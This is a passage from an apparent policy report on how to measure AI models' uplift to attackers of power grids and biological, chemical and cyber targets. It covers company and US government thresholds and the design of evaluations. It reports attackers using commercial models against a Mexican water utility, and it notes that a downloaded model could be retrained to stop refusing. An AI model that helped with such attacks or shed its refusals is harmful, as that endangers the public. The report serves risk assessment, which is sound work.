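Kellerer and Hagenmeyer examined whether defenders would notice such attacks. In *GridStratLLM* (2026), they ran attack plans from four leading models against two systems that monitor industrial networks, and recorded 436 attacks on a testbed that included real hardware. Most ranges don't measure detection. Early detection gives staff a chance to stop an attack, provided somebody reads the alert and knows what to do.

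Two smaller tests show how much the result can depend on the people running them. Researchers at the security company Forescout got AI to adapt existing attacks to industrial controllers, but only with heavy input from the researchers and more than $500 of model use, according to TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT*. TechRadar concludes that this made the method impractical for criminals. The need for expert help is a more convincing obstacle than the money, which would hardly deter anyone. By contrast, Alias Robotics' *Dragos OT CTF 2025* reports that the company's own agent reached the top ten in a contest of industrial security puzzles for €1.44, though these were separate problems with known solutions.

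Energy companies can use the US Department of Energy's new AI testbed to find out how easily someone could manipulate a model or make it leak information, as FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* explains. The testbed doesn't measure how much a model could help someone attack a power company.

The published tests cover the four requirements for a lasting blackout very unevenly:

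| What the attacker needs | Closest tests | What remains unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the control network | Cooling Tower, Booz Allen's factory | Success against staff who respond |
| Knowledge of the installation | *CritBench*, Frenos's planning test | Learning an unfamiliar site from incomplete documents |
| Equipment to rehearse on | Pacific Northwest's model water plant | Whether an attacker could obtain or imitate the equipment |
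| A way to keep the power off | None | How long operators would need to recover |

None of these tests measures uplift either. In each, a model worked alone or with experts, and no comparison group of attackers attempted the same task without the model.

### How much protection engineering knowledge provides

Kaspersky, a Russian security company, argues that attackers usually fail to damage industrial plants because they don't understand the machinery. Its researchers reviewed about forty attacks on industrial organisations from the second quarter of 2026. Only a handful reached the machinery, and the researchers described many modern attempts as "timid, lazy, or clumsy", according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026).

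One of the programs in the review was meant to damage Israeli water plants. Its author had finished the part that spread the program but not the part that would have changed the plants' operation. In another case, an intruder destroyed the compressors of a food producer's refrigeration system, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding it. Sending a command to a machine was easy in both cases, but the second attacker also understood the equipment well enough to know which command would break it.

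This supports Assante and Lee's account of Stage 2. An attack on a grid should be harder still, because engineers design grids to keep working after the loss of a single major component. Protective devices also disconnect equipment when they detect a fault, and staff can often switch to manual control.

But a language model might supply some of this knowledge. Principles of electrical and mechanical engineering are in textbooks, and models can explain them to someone who has never worked in a plant. Help Net Security suggests that the gap between wanting to damage a plant and knowing how to do it has begun to close. Facts about a particular site, and the judgment of people who have run it for years, are much less likely to be in a model's training data.

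Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against several government organisations in Mexico and a water utility in the Monterrey area. The industrial security company Dragos found that the attacker seriously breached the utility's ordinary network and then tried to get into its operational technology, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*. There was no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems. Dragos concluded that AI had made it quicker to find the target and plan an approach, according to Help Net Security.

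The models therefore gave the attacker some help with Stage 1, and possibly with choosing a route to Stage 2. One failed attempt is not enough to tell whether the remaining barrier was engineering knowledge or a well-separated network, because the attacker never got far enough to need that knowledge. The models were also older than the ones Booz Allen tested.

Poorly secured devices can give attackers an easier route. Assante and Lee warned in 2015 that an attacker can skip Stage 1 when a company connects control equipment directly to the internet. In the six months before October 2026, attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states, causing pressure loss and flooding, and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. No one has publicly attributed these incidents to AI. The British plant was reportedly small, and according to the security company TrendAI, the government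 said the wider energy system was never at risk.

Making attempts take less effort helps attackers who will accept any victim much more than those who want a particular city to lose power. If each attempt on an exposed site has a 1% chance of causing a disruption, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of causing at least one. Being able to make more attempts therefore helps this attacker a great deal, even without any engineering knowledge. An attacker with one target can't try again at a hundred other sites and may lose access after the first failure.

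The need for site-specific knowledge and the presence of physical safeguards are good reasons to doubt that current models would let a novice black out a large area for days. Smaller incidents already happen without much skill, so these obstacles don't justify dismissing them. An evaluation that counted only regional blackouts would miss these incidents.

### Measuring harm to a grid

A model that completes every step of a simulated attack may have caused no outage at all, so evaluators also need to measure what happens to the electricity supply. They can record the load lost, in megawatts, which shows how much demand went unmet at the worst moment. Customer-hours also take account of duration. If nᵢ customers are without power for tᵢ hours, then

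customer-hours = Σᵢ nᵢtᵢ

The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid cut electricity to 230,000 customers for between one and six hours each, so the total loss was between 230,000 and 1.38 million customer-hours. If staff reconnected customers at a steady rate between the first hour and the sixth, the average outage lasted 3.5 hours and the total was about 805,000 customer-hours.

Manual recovery greatly reduced that figure. If every customer had waited three days for power, the same attack would have caused 16.6 million customer-hours of outage, about twelve times the upper limit. A test that ends when a model switches off the power would give both outcomes the same score.

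Outages with the same total customer-hours can also differ in harm. An outage that affected 2,000 customers for nearly five days would total 230,000 customer-hours, the same as one hour for all 230,000 customers in Ukraine. Most people can manage an hour without electricity, but after several days in winter they may be in danger. Evaluators should therefore report the number of customers and the length of the outage as well as the total, and count hospitals and water pumps separately.

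Customer-hours also exclude damage that doesn't reach customers. A 50-megawatt plant that stayed offline for four days would lose up to 4,800 megawatt-hours of generation, but might add no customer-hours of outage if other plants made up the difference. The owner would still have to pay for the lost output and any repairs.

NATO's annual Locked Shields exercise already uses electricity supply as a measure of success. For the exercise's 16th edition, the SANS Institute built a power-generation system with nearly 70 physical control devices, which 16 teams had to defend against live attacks. The teams had to keep the generators running as well as detect the intruders, according to Computer Weekly's *Sans Institute preps live systems for Nato cyber exercise*. The teams were human, but evaluators could use a similar system to compare how attackers perform with and without an AI model while trained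 operators try to restore the supply.

They could then express uplift as a change in expected harm, which is the chance of causing an outage multiplied by its average size. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of causing an outage as large as the 2015 one, at 805,000 customer-hours. The expected harm is 16,100 customer-hours. One model might double the chance of success to 4%, and another might leave it at 2% but help the attacker make the outage last twice as long. Both would raise the expected harm to 32,200 customer-hours. A test that recorded only whether the attack succeeded would detect only the first model's uplift.

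## How companies and governments set thresholds

A threshold links evidence about a model to an action, such as adding safeguards, restricting a release or giving a government early access. Companies and governments have to decide what evidence to use. Training compute is easy to check but is a weak indicator of uplift. Thresholds defined by uplift relate more directly to the danger, but available tests rarely show conclusively whether a model has crossed them.

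### Training compute

The European Union's AI Act sorts general-purpose models mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model is about as capable as the most advanced ones and poses a systemic risk. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

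A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it, and the European Commission can designate a model that used less. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists what the Commission should consider: the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the types of input and output, results on benchmarks and other evaluations, and the number of users. It presumes a large market impact once at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access. The list doesn't include a comparison of what an actor could accomplish with and without the model.

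President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used a similar trigger. Developers who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to report to the government and share their safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, low enough to cover some of the specialised systems that general benchmarks miss. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

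Training compute has several advantages as a trigger for closer testing. A developer can estimate it before training begins, which gives a regulator time to prepare. It doesn't depend on how well anyone prompts the model or on whether the model refuses to answer. A compute threshold also spares small developers the paperwork. Ren and colleagues found that compute correlates with hazardous knowledge across a wide range of models.

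It is much less useful as a measure of danger. Reflection, a company that lets anyone download its models, describes its first one in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token, and Reflection initially trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so

compute ≈ 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

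That is a third of the EU threshold. Reflection then used 10,500 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes and failures at tasks. If each chip averaged more than about 260 trillion useful operations per second, this stage would push the total over 10²⁵ operations. Beam's legal status could therefore depend on how efficiently the chips ran, which does not affect the model's knowledge. Beam scored far above human experts on a text-only version of the Virology Capabilities Test.

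A fixed compute threshold also becomes less informative as training methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. If that pace held for three years, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using about 4 × 10²³. Users can also add capability after training by giving a model tools or a larger token budget, as the cyber tests showed.

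Companies and governments also can't use compute to distinguish between threats. In Gupta and colleagues' study, the Amazon model gave material uplift in radiological planning but not in the other three fields, although its compute was the same for all four.

### Decisions under uncertainty

AI companies usually define their thresholds by what a model would let someone do. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) measures, which include stronger protection against theft and filters for conversations about weapons. The threshold for these measures was that a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had not established that Opus 4 crossed this threshold, but it applied the measures because it could no longer clearly rule out the risk,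 which it had done for earlier models.

Anthropic relied heavily on the planning trial, although the result fell well short of the company's own threshold. Anthropic also used question sets and the opinions of outside experts who had tested the model. No single result was decisive, so its staff had to judge whether several worrying but inconclusive results left enough doubt to justify the safeguards.

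A simple calculation shows why this can be reasonable. Suppose safeguards cost 1 unit and would prevent an expected 50 units of harm if the model were dangerous. They are worth adding whenever

probability that the model is dangerous > 1 / 50 = 2%

A developer could think a model was probably harmless and still be right to restrict it. The decision to add safeguards isn't evidence that the model gives anyone uplift, though journalists and rival companies may treat it that way.

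OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use software, as "High" in biology. A model reaches this level if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI had results from question sets on virology and laboratory protocols, and assessments by outside biologists. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition and was acting as a precaution. As in Anthropic's case, the tests could not rule out the danger, and company staff decided how much doubt to accept.

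Once the question sets saturate, no leading model can pass a rule-out test, so every new leading model is assigned the same level. The level still determines which safeguards apply, but it no longer distinguishes between these models. Companies then have to decide whether a model has reached the next level, which requires different evidence.

Anthropic now distinguishes two levels of help with chemical or biological weapons. CB-1 covers helping people with basic technical training make known weapons. CB-2 covers helping expert-backed teams make novel weapons that could do far more damage. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

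Without a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, the public case for CB-1 rests on on-screen tests and expert opinion. Judgment matters even more for CB-2. Evaluators can't write an answer key for an exam on novel weapons, because someone would first have to design the weapons. They can only test related skills, such as planning original research, and ask specialists whether the model's ideas would work. Opus 5.5's weak results in Reilly and colleagues' test of choosing the next experiment are consistent with Anthropic's decision but provide little support for it, because the test was small and didn't involve weapons.

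A model meets OpenAI's highest cyber level, "Critical", if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was at this level, and on 1 September it gave the model that rating.

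Testing can settle more of this question in cybersecurity than in biology. Evaluators can let a model search copies of real software for vulnerabilities, and a working exploit proves that it found one. But they still have to judge which systems count as well protected and how many the model must exploit to meet the threshold. Neither definition requires a comparison with what human attackers could already do, so "Critical" describes the model's skill rather than its uplift.

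*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

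The scores cover what companies promise in writing, so a low score doesn't mean a company made a bad decision. But without a stated risk tolerance, outsiders can't check a borderline decision. They can't tell how high the planning trial's result should have been before Anthropic acted, because no document connects that result to an acceptable probability of an attack.

### Beam and the moving baseline

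Reflection instead rates a model "Limited" if it causes no material shift in the balance between attack and defence, and no material expansion of threats relative to comparable open-weight models, which anyone can download. Reflection gave Beam this rating for biological weapons after comparing it with 12 such models.

| Test | Beam | Best of the 13 models | Human reference score | Beam's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
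| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.5% | 59.3% | 33% | 8th |
| World-Class Biology | 37.9% | 47.9% | 14% | 8th |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 52% | 56.4% | 21.1% | joint 3rd |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 61% | 61% | 31% | 1st |
| Designing DNA fragments | 82.1% | 100% | none | 11th |
| Getting DNA orders past safety screening | 27.9% | 46.2% | none | 11th |

Beam beat the human reference score on all four tests that had one. These results would be a reason for concern under a standard based on human expertise, but they are reassuring under Reflection's standard because other downloadable models do about as well. Beam's first place on the pathogen test means little, since five models scored within a point of each other and a 100-question test has a margin of error of about ten points.

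Reflection also ran a small trial in which twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a pandemic virus. Ten used a pre-release version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, without knowing which model they had. An expert scored each plan against 14 weighted indicators. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4. But eight people with Kimi K3 and nine with Beam scored zero, and one plan with 56 points accounted for about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's total.

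Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't support this, because it had no group working without a model. It is weak evidence even for comparing the two models with each other. If 10% of people could write a useful plan with the existing model, the new model would have to raise that share to about 60% for a trial with ten people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

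Refusals may also explain part of the result. On a separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biological requests, while Kimi K3 refused at most 35.9%. If refusals held back the people using Beam, the result would not apply to someone who downloaded the model and trained it to stop refusing.

Reflection based its chemical rating on even less evidence. Beam scored 62.4% on WMDP's chemistry questions, where the 13 models ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%, and Reflection considered this score alongside an outside assessment and its own view of real-world barriers. For cyber, it used 50 private challenges from Irregular, ten of which were long attack scenarios. These tests measure something closer to the actual harm, but again no human attackers took part.

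There is a good argument for comparing a model with what people can already download. If Beam really gives attackers no more help than Kimi K3, withholding it would deny legitimate users a useful model without stopping any attacker. The *Beam Model Technical Report* states this reasoning explicitly, unlike many company policies.

However, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so the small steps described under marginal risk can compound. If developers treat an increase of up to a fraction g as immaterial, then after n releases, each at that limit, the accepted level has grown by a factor of

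(1 + g)ⁿ

If each release raises the baseline by g = 10%, ten releases raise it by a factor of 2.6, although no developer has exceeded its own limit. In practice, g is at least as large as the smallest difference the tests can detect, so less sensitive tests allow larger increases. The baseline also rises when a developer releases a model without testing it for biological risk, which makes the next model, from a more careful developer, look safe by comparison.

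In November 2026, on the text-only part of a revised Virology Capabilities Test, four downloadable models matched or beat the record GPT-5.5 had set in April. The two versions of the test aren't strictly comparable, but a developer using Reflection's rule would now treat such a score as normal.

Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and they warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 avoids this problem, because a model released in 2024 can't make a 2026 model look safer. However, the comparison doesn't show how much risk a single release adds.

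### Executive Order 14409

The US government chose a threshold for cyber capability alone. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which prints the order in full, the procedure works as follows:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the development of a classified process for testing models' advanced cyber capabilities, and use it to find the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
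2. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to strengthen their defences.

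The order does not authorise any licence or approval requirement, so a company may ignore the procedure. An earlier draft included a request for 90 days of access, according to IBM's *White House order creates classified benchmark for advanced AI models*.

This threshold only identifies the models that the government wants to examine and use first, and crossing it doesn't stop a release. A developer therefore loses some time and confidentiality if its model is designated by mistake, while a missed designation could leave defenders unprepared. That would justify a fairly low threshold based on model-alone tests, even though such tests don't measure uplift. Blocking a product on the same evidence would be harder to justify.

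#### What is known of its implementation

Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that the White House said on 3 August that the framework was complete, but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using it. tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, relaying Axios, adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The criteria for coverage and the method of assessment would go only to developers and researchers who needed them. An official told Axios that the government wouldn't necessarily publish something just because it wasn't classified.

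On 4 August the White House discussed the framework with more than ten companies. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that officials told the companies the voluntary tests would not include open-weight models for the time being. This is a serious gap because testing before release matters most for these models. Nobody can withdraw them once people have downloaded them, whereas a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. Kimi K3 had completed AISI's simulated network attack only weeks before the meeting.

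Later in August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026). The framework was still not public on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the NSA has designated any model, or what qualifies a model for designation.

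The government has also restricted models by other means. 高 reports that in mid-June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved each partner. Five Democratic senators then asked the White House what standards it used to evaluate models and what the case against Anthropic's models had been. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the arrangement "soft compliance" because companies have little room to refuse once the White House considers a model a security risk. If she is right, officials' willingness to restrict a model without a formal threshold matters more than the threshold itself.

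#### The civilian testing centre

CAISI, the former U.S. AI Safety Institute, is a civilian centre at the Commerce Department that tests models under separate agreements. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give the centre versions with reduced safeguards or none, which makes a low score more informative. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part.

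OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their older agreements, so all five leading American developers were now participating, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The centre evaluates biological and chemical risks as well as cyber capability, but it has no permanent basis in law.

The centre's position has since weakened. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, says the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research on how safely models perform. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear this could lead the centre to soften its findings to suit the technology industry, while others think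 closer ties could bring more money and influence. The centre, now called CAISSI, did release DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry questions, with Scale AI in October, but this does not replace published assessments of named models.

### Criticisms of the order

The order's focus on cyber is understandable, because models had recently made large advances there and the government wanted help repairing software. But in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, Rosen and O'Brien collect objections from researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank. One of them, Theo Bearman, argues that the designation should also consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, as well as a model's ability to speed up AI research. Otherwise, a model that gave substantial help with a pathogen could remain uncovered because its cyber skills were ordinary.

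The civilian centre already tests for biological and chemical risks, which partly answers this objection. But a worrying result in those tests doesn't make a model "covered", so it wouldn't trigger the early access that the order offers for cyber.

Joe O'Brien, a co-author of the collection, wants the NSA to consider models that companies never intend to release. Companies often use their strongest models internally first, and the order's 30-day window only makes sense for a model that will be released to others. Bearman points out that outside evaluators have struggled to reach firm conclusions in the short time companies gave them. The order sets a maximum of 30 days and no minimum. Thirty days may be enough for automated puzzles and cyber ranges, but the bench work alone in the 2025 biology laboratory trial took eight weeks.

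The Congressional Research Service says the framework could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, officials define coverage too narrowly, or the review is too short to reveal a problem. It also notes that the order provides no new money for the work.

The strongest objection is that nobody checks the NSA's tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the agency's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. If a test has a flawed task or a badly chosen cut-off, no outside expert could notice. Such errors are common even in public benchmarks, where thousands of people can look for them.

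The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres have secure facilities and cleared staff, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. This would be an improvement, but the centres wouldn't be fully independent, because they would be checking the judgment of the government that funds them. They might be reluctant to tell an important sponsor that its test doesn't work.

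In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord in which they agreed to monitor cyber, biological and chemical capabilities and to let an external auditor or evaluator assess their controls. But the accord is voluntary and sets no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore pass their audits under quite different standards, and neither audit would check the NSA's threshold.

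### The case for secrecy

In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) criticises the order but acknowledges a good reason to classify the cyber test. If foreign governments could study it, they could work out which exploits the United States can and can't detect. If the test were built on unrepaired flaws in real software, publishing it would also show attackers how to exploit them.

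Keeping the tests secret also makes their results more reliable, because a developer can't train its model to pass or fail tasks that nobody outside the government has seen. The government might be able to build more realistic tests than companies can. IBM quotes Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, as writing that the government has access to classified systems and a view of security threats that the private sector lacks.

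The argument is strongest for nuclear weapons. In biology, a company can hire virologists to write questions and grade the answers. But much of the information needed to judge an answer about nuclear weapon design is classified under US law, so a company's own staff can't write a reliable answer key. They may not be able to tell whether a model's answer is dangerous or only sounds plausible.

Specialists with security clearances therefore have to question the model in a secure setting and judge its answers themselves. Anthropic has worked this way since 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons. The agency also gave Anthropic a list of warning signs in conversations, which it could share without revealing the secrets behind them. Anthropic used the list to build a filter.

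Even the results can be sensitive. A specialist who tells a company that an answer is correct has confirmed a secret. A published score would reveal less, but someone who learned that a model was right 90% of the time would have good reason to trust its answers. The most dangerous part of this field therefore cannot have a benchmark with public questions, answers and scores, as is normal for general capability.

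The government could explain what its threshold means and still keep the test's tasks and answers secret, as DualChem's questions have been. It could describe the capability that makes a model "covered" and the type of attacker it has in mind, and publish the test's error rate on models of known ability and the number of models it has designated.

Congress could also see more than the public. Hickok objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. Auditors with clearances could examine the nuclear and cyber tests without publishing any answers. Secrecy also carries a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models and cyber threats in government systems would make those systems a target.

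## What a purpose-built evaluation must measure

General benchmarks start from the model, whereas an evaluation of uplift has to start from a particular harm and a particular actor. In August 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published a guide for policymakers that takes this approach. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, by Carter Musheno, recommends measuring six things:

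1. the harmful outcome, and the point at which it becomes feasible
2. the actor, and the skills and resources that actor already has
3. the bottleneck that the model relieves
4. how much faster, larger, more reliable or harder to detect the activity becomes, and how much less skill it takes
5. what people still have to do themselves, and which physical obstacles are left
6. any help the same capability gives to defenders

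Musheno pictures an actor climbing a ladder towards a gate, the point where the harm becomes feasible for that actor. The rungs are expertise, money, equipment, materials and access, and a state starts with far more of them than a novice. A model can add some rungs, such as instructions or working code, but not physical equipment such as centrifuges. The same model might therefore bring one actor to the gate and leave another far below it.

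The Biothreat Benchmark Generation project had already built a test on principles similar to those in CSIS's checklist, for attacks using bacteria. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team mapped the threat pathway before writing any questions. Ten biosecurity experts helped the team divide the pathway into nine categories, from deciding to seek a biological weapon to avoiding detection, and then into 27 elements and 117 tasks. Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask, and the team kept 1,361 of them.

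The map helps because a total score can hide a dangerous pattern. A model might answer only a quarter of the questions correctly, but those answers could together amount to fairly complete instructions for one task. Without the map, the model would look weak. A model can also seem to improve a great deal by learning a single piece of knowledge that 10 or 20 questions depend on.

### The harm, the actor and the comparison

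Evaluators who don't first specify the harm they want to detect may test whatever is easiest to test. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* advises CAISI to rank biological risks by their outcomes, identify the capabilities tied to the most important outcomes, and only then build tests. Otherwise, the guide warns, evaluators could concentrate on lower-consequence risks.

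Ackerman and colleagues give more weight to small, unskilled groups. These groups are more likely than capable ones to attempt an attack, they may gain more from a model, and they can still do substantial harm. The two threats can be equally important. For example, 20 small groups that each had a 5% chance of injuring 100 people would cause 100 expected injuries, the same number as one capable group with a 1% chance of injuring 10,000. But tests for the two threats would have little in common, so each needs its own specification.

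An evaluation has to describe the actor's money, equipment and access as well as their knowledge. An answer that greatly helps a small extremist cell may be worthless to a state weapons programme. CSIS wants tests that compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can accomplish with and without a model. Researchers can recruit novices and experts, but they would have to use specialists with similar resources to stand in for a state programme.

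CSIS treats the comparison condition as the purpose of the whole exercise, although its list does not include it as a separate item. The biothreat project built a comparison into its choice of questions by removing those that someone could easily answer with ordinary search tools. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes a starting pool of more than 7,000 candidate questions, some from existing benchmarks and some from exercises in which participants played attackers. After the project also removed duplicates and ran quality checks, 1,010 questions remained.

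This filter is a cheap substitute for a control group, but it goes out of date as downloadable models improve. To measure marginal risk, evaluators would need to repeat it with the best downloadable model and keep the original results as a fixed baseline. The filter also treats questions separately, whereas a patient person with a search engine might piece together an answer over several months.

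### The bottleneck and the size of the change

The bottleneck deserves most of the testing effort because, as in the three-stage example, the same improvement can matter many times more there than at another stage. The biothreat map is a useful starting point for finding the bottleneck because the experts marked each task as essential or merely helpful, but it contains no failure rates. Evaluators would still need to first watch people of the specified type attempt safe versions of the essential tasks without a model and record where they fail.

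Attackers may also have more than one route. The experts found that an attack often involves loops and alternative pathways, so the team stopped calling it a "chain". Suppose an actor has two ways to pass a stage, one with a 20% chance of success and the other with a 10% chance, and takes the better one. A model that raises the 10% route to 60% triples the actor's chance of passing that stage, but evaluators who tested only the 20% route would see no change.

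The effect on the actor then has several parts:

- **Success** is the share of people or teams who complete the task.
- **Speed** is how long the task takes, measured across everyone who started and not just those who finished.
- **Scale** is how many targets an actor can attack, or how much of something they can produce, with a fixed budget and deadline.
- **Required skill** can be expressed as equivalent training. If unaided people succeed 15% of the time after one year of training and 40% after three, novices who succeed 30% of the time with a model have gained the equivalent of roughly two years.

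The biothreat project instead asked experts to rate a model's answers. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested the questions on a downloadable model in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*. They left the model unnamed to avoid helping attackers. Fifteen experts rated 942 answers on several scales. The table gives the share of answers that reached two thresholds on the ten-point scales for accuracy, completeness and hazard to the public.

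| Rating | At least 6 | At least 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.7% | 62.8% |
| Completeness | 42.3% | 13.0% |
| Hazard | 17.8% | 5.0% |
| All three | 10.0% | 1.0% |

A test of accuracy alone would have flagged nearly nine in ten answers, but only one in ten was also reasonably complete and potentially hazardous. This is good evidence that accuracy, which most question sets measure, is a poor measure of how useful an answer would be to an attacker.

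Another of the pilot's measures, the share of answers that were either hazardous or both accurate and complete, is unreliable. The paper reports 47.6% overall but at least 75.9% in every category, and an overall share can't be lower than the share in every category. The category figures are close to those for accuracy alone, so their calculation may have left out completeness.

The pilot also provides only indirect evidence of uplift, because nobody tried to use the answers. The experts rated the likelihood that a typical user would accept them at 81 out of 100 on average, but a novice who accepts an accurate, incomplete answer may still fail at the task.

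### Remaining barriers and help for defenders

Evaluators should record the barriers that a model leaves in place, because these limit what a result implies about real harm. They should also count every human intervention. If an agent completes a task only after an expert has corrected it twice, an actor without an expert still lacks the expertise the task required.

The biothreat questions cover some barriers outside biology, such as choosing a target, but the team kept the set specific to biological attacks by removing questions about problems common to many kinds of terrorism, such as communicating secretly. An attacker who can't keep a project secret may still fail, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model had removed every barrier.

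A list of barriers also helps governments choose safeguards. If a model provides instructions but not materials, checks on suppliers become more valuable. CSIS recommends aiming each safeguard at the barrier that AI is weakening.

CSIS includes defenders because they can often use the same capability as attackers. It cites a US government competition in which AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. After the July 2026 attack, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. The biothreat questions don't measure this benefit to defenders.

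Evaluators could measure a model's effect on attack and defence by giving it to attackers, defenders, both or neither. Suppose an attack succeeds 20% of the time when neither side has the model, 50% when only the attackers do, 10% when only the defenders do and 25% when both do. Early access for defenders would halve the success rate, while a general release would raise it slightly. Organisations too slow to adopt the model would face the 50% rate. A single figure for net benefit would hide these differences, so evaluators should report the four results separately.

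### Proxy tasks that predict the real one

To reduce risk, tests often replace a dangerous organism with a harmless one. Ackerman and colleagues object to this substitution in written tests because the public information about the two organisms can differ. Less information is usually available about laboratory work with a controlled pathogen than with a common laboratory species, but far more may be available about the pathogen's history as a weapon. A model's score on the harmless organism might therefore be too high or too low. Their questions can name real agents at less risk because the question set has no answer key.

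Laboratory trials with novices have to use harmless materials, so researchers need evidence that success at this proxy task predicts success at the real one. They can start by testing people whose ability they already know. Professionals who do similar legitimate work should pass, and people with no relevant experience should mostly fail.

Researchers could also compare the proxy with a harder, lawful task in a properly licensed laboratory. Suppose that, among trainees working without a model, 60% of those who pass the proxy also pass the harder task, compared with 10% of those who fail the proxy. If a model raises the pass rate on the proxy from 20% to 50%, the predicted pass rates on the harder task are

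without the model: 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 20%

with the model: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 35%

A 30-percentage-point gain on the proxy becomes a 15-point gain on the harder task. Even that estimate may be too high, because someone who passes by following a model's instructions may have less skill than someone who passes unaided. If only 40% of those who passed with the model could do the harder task, the predicted rate would be 25% and the gain only five points. Any check of whether the proxy predicts performance on the harder task therefore has to include people using models.

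Proxies for cyberattacks are easier to check because evaluators can run the same attack on a simulated controller and on a real one in an isolated laboratory, then compare the results.

### Elicitation, private questions and sample size

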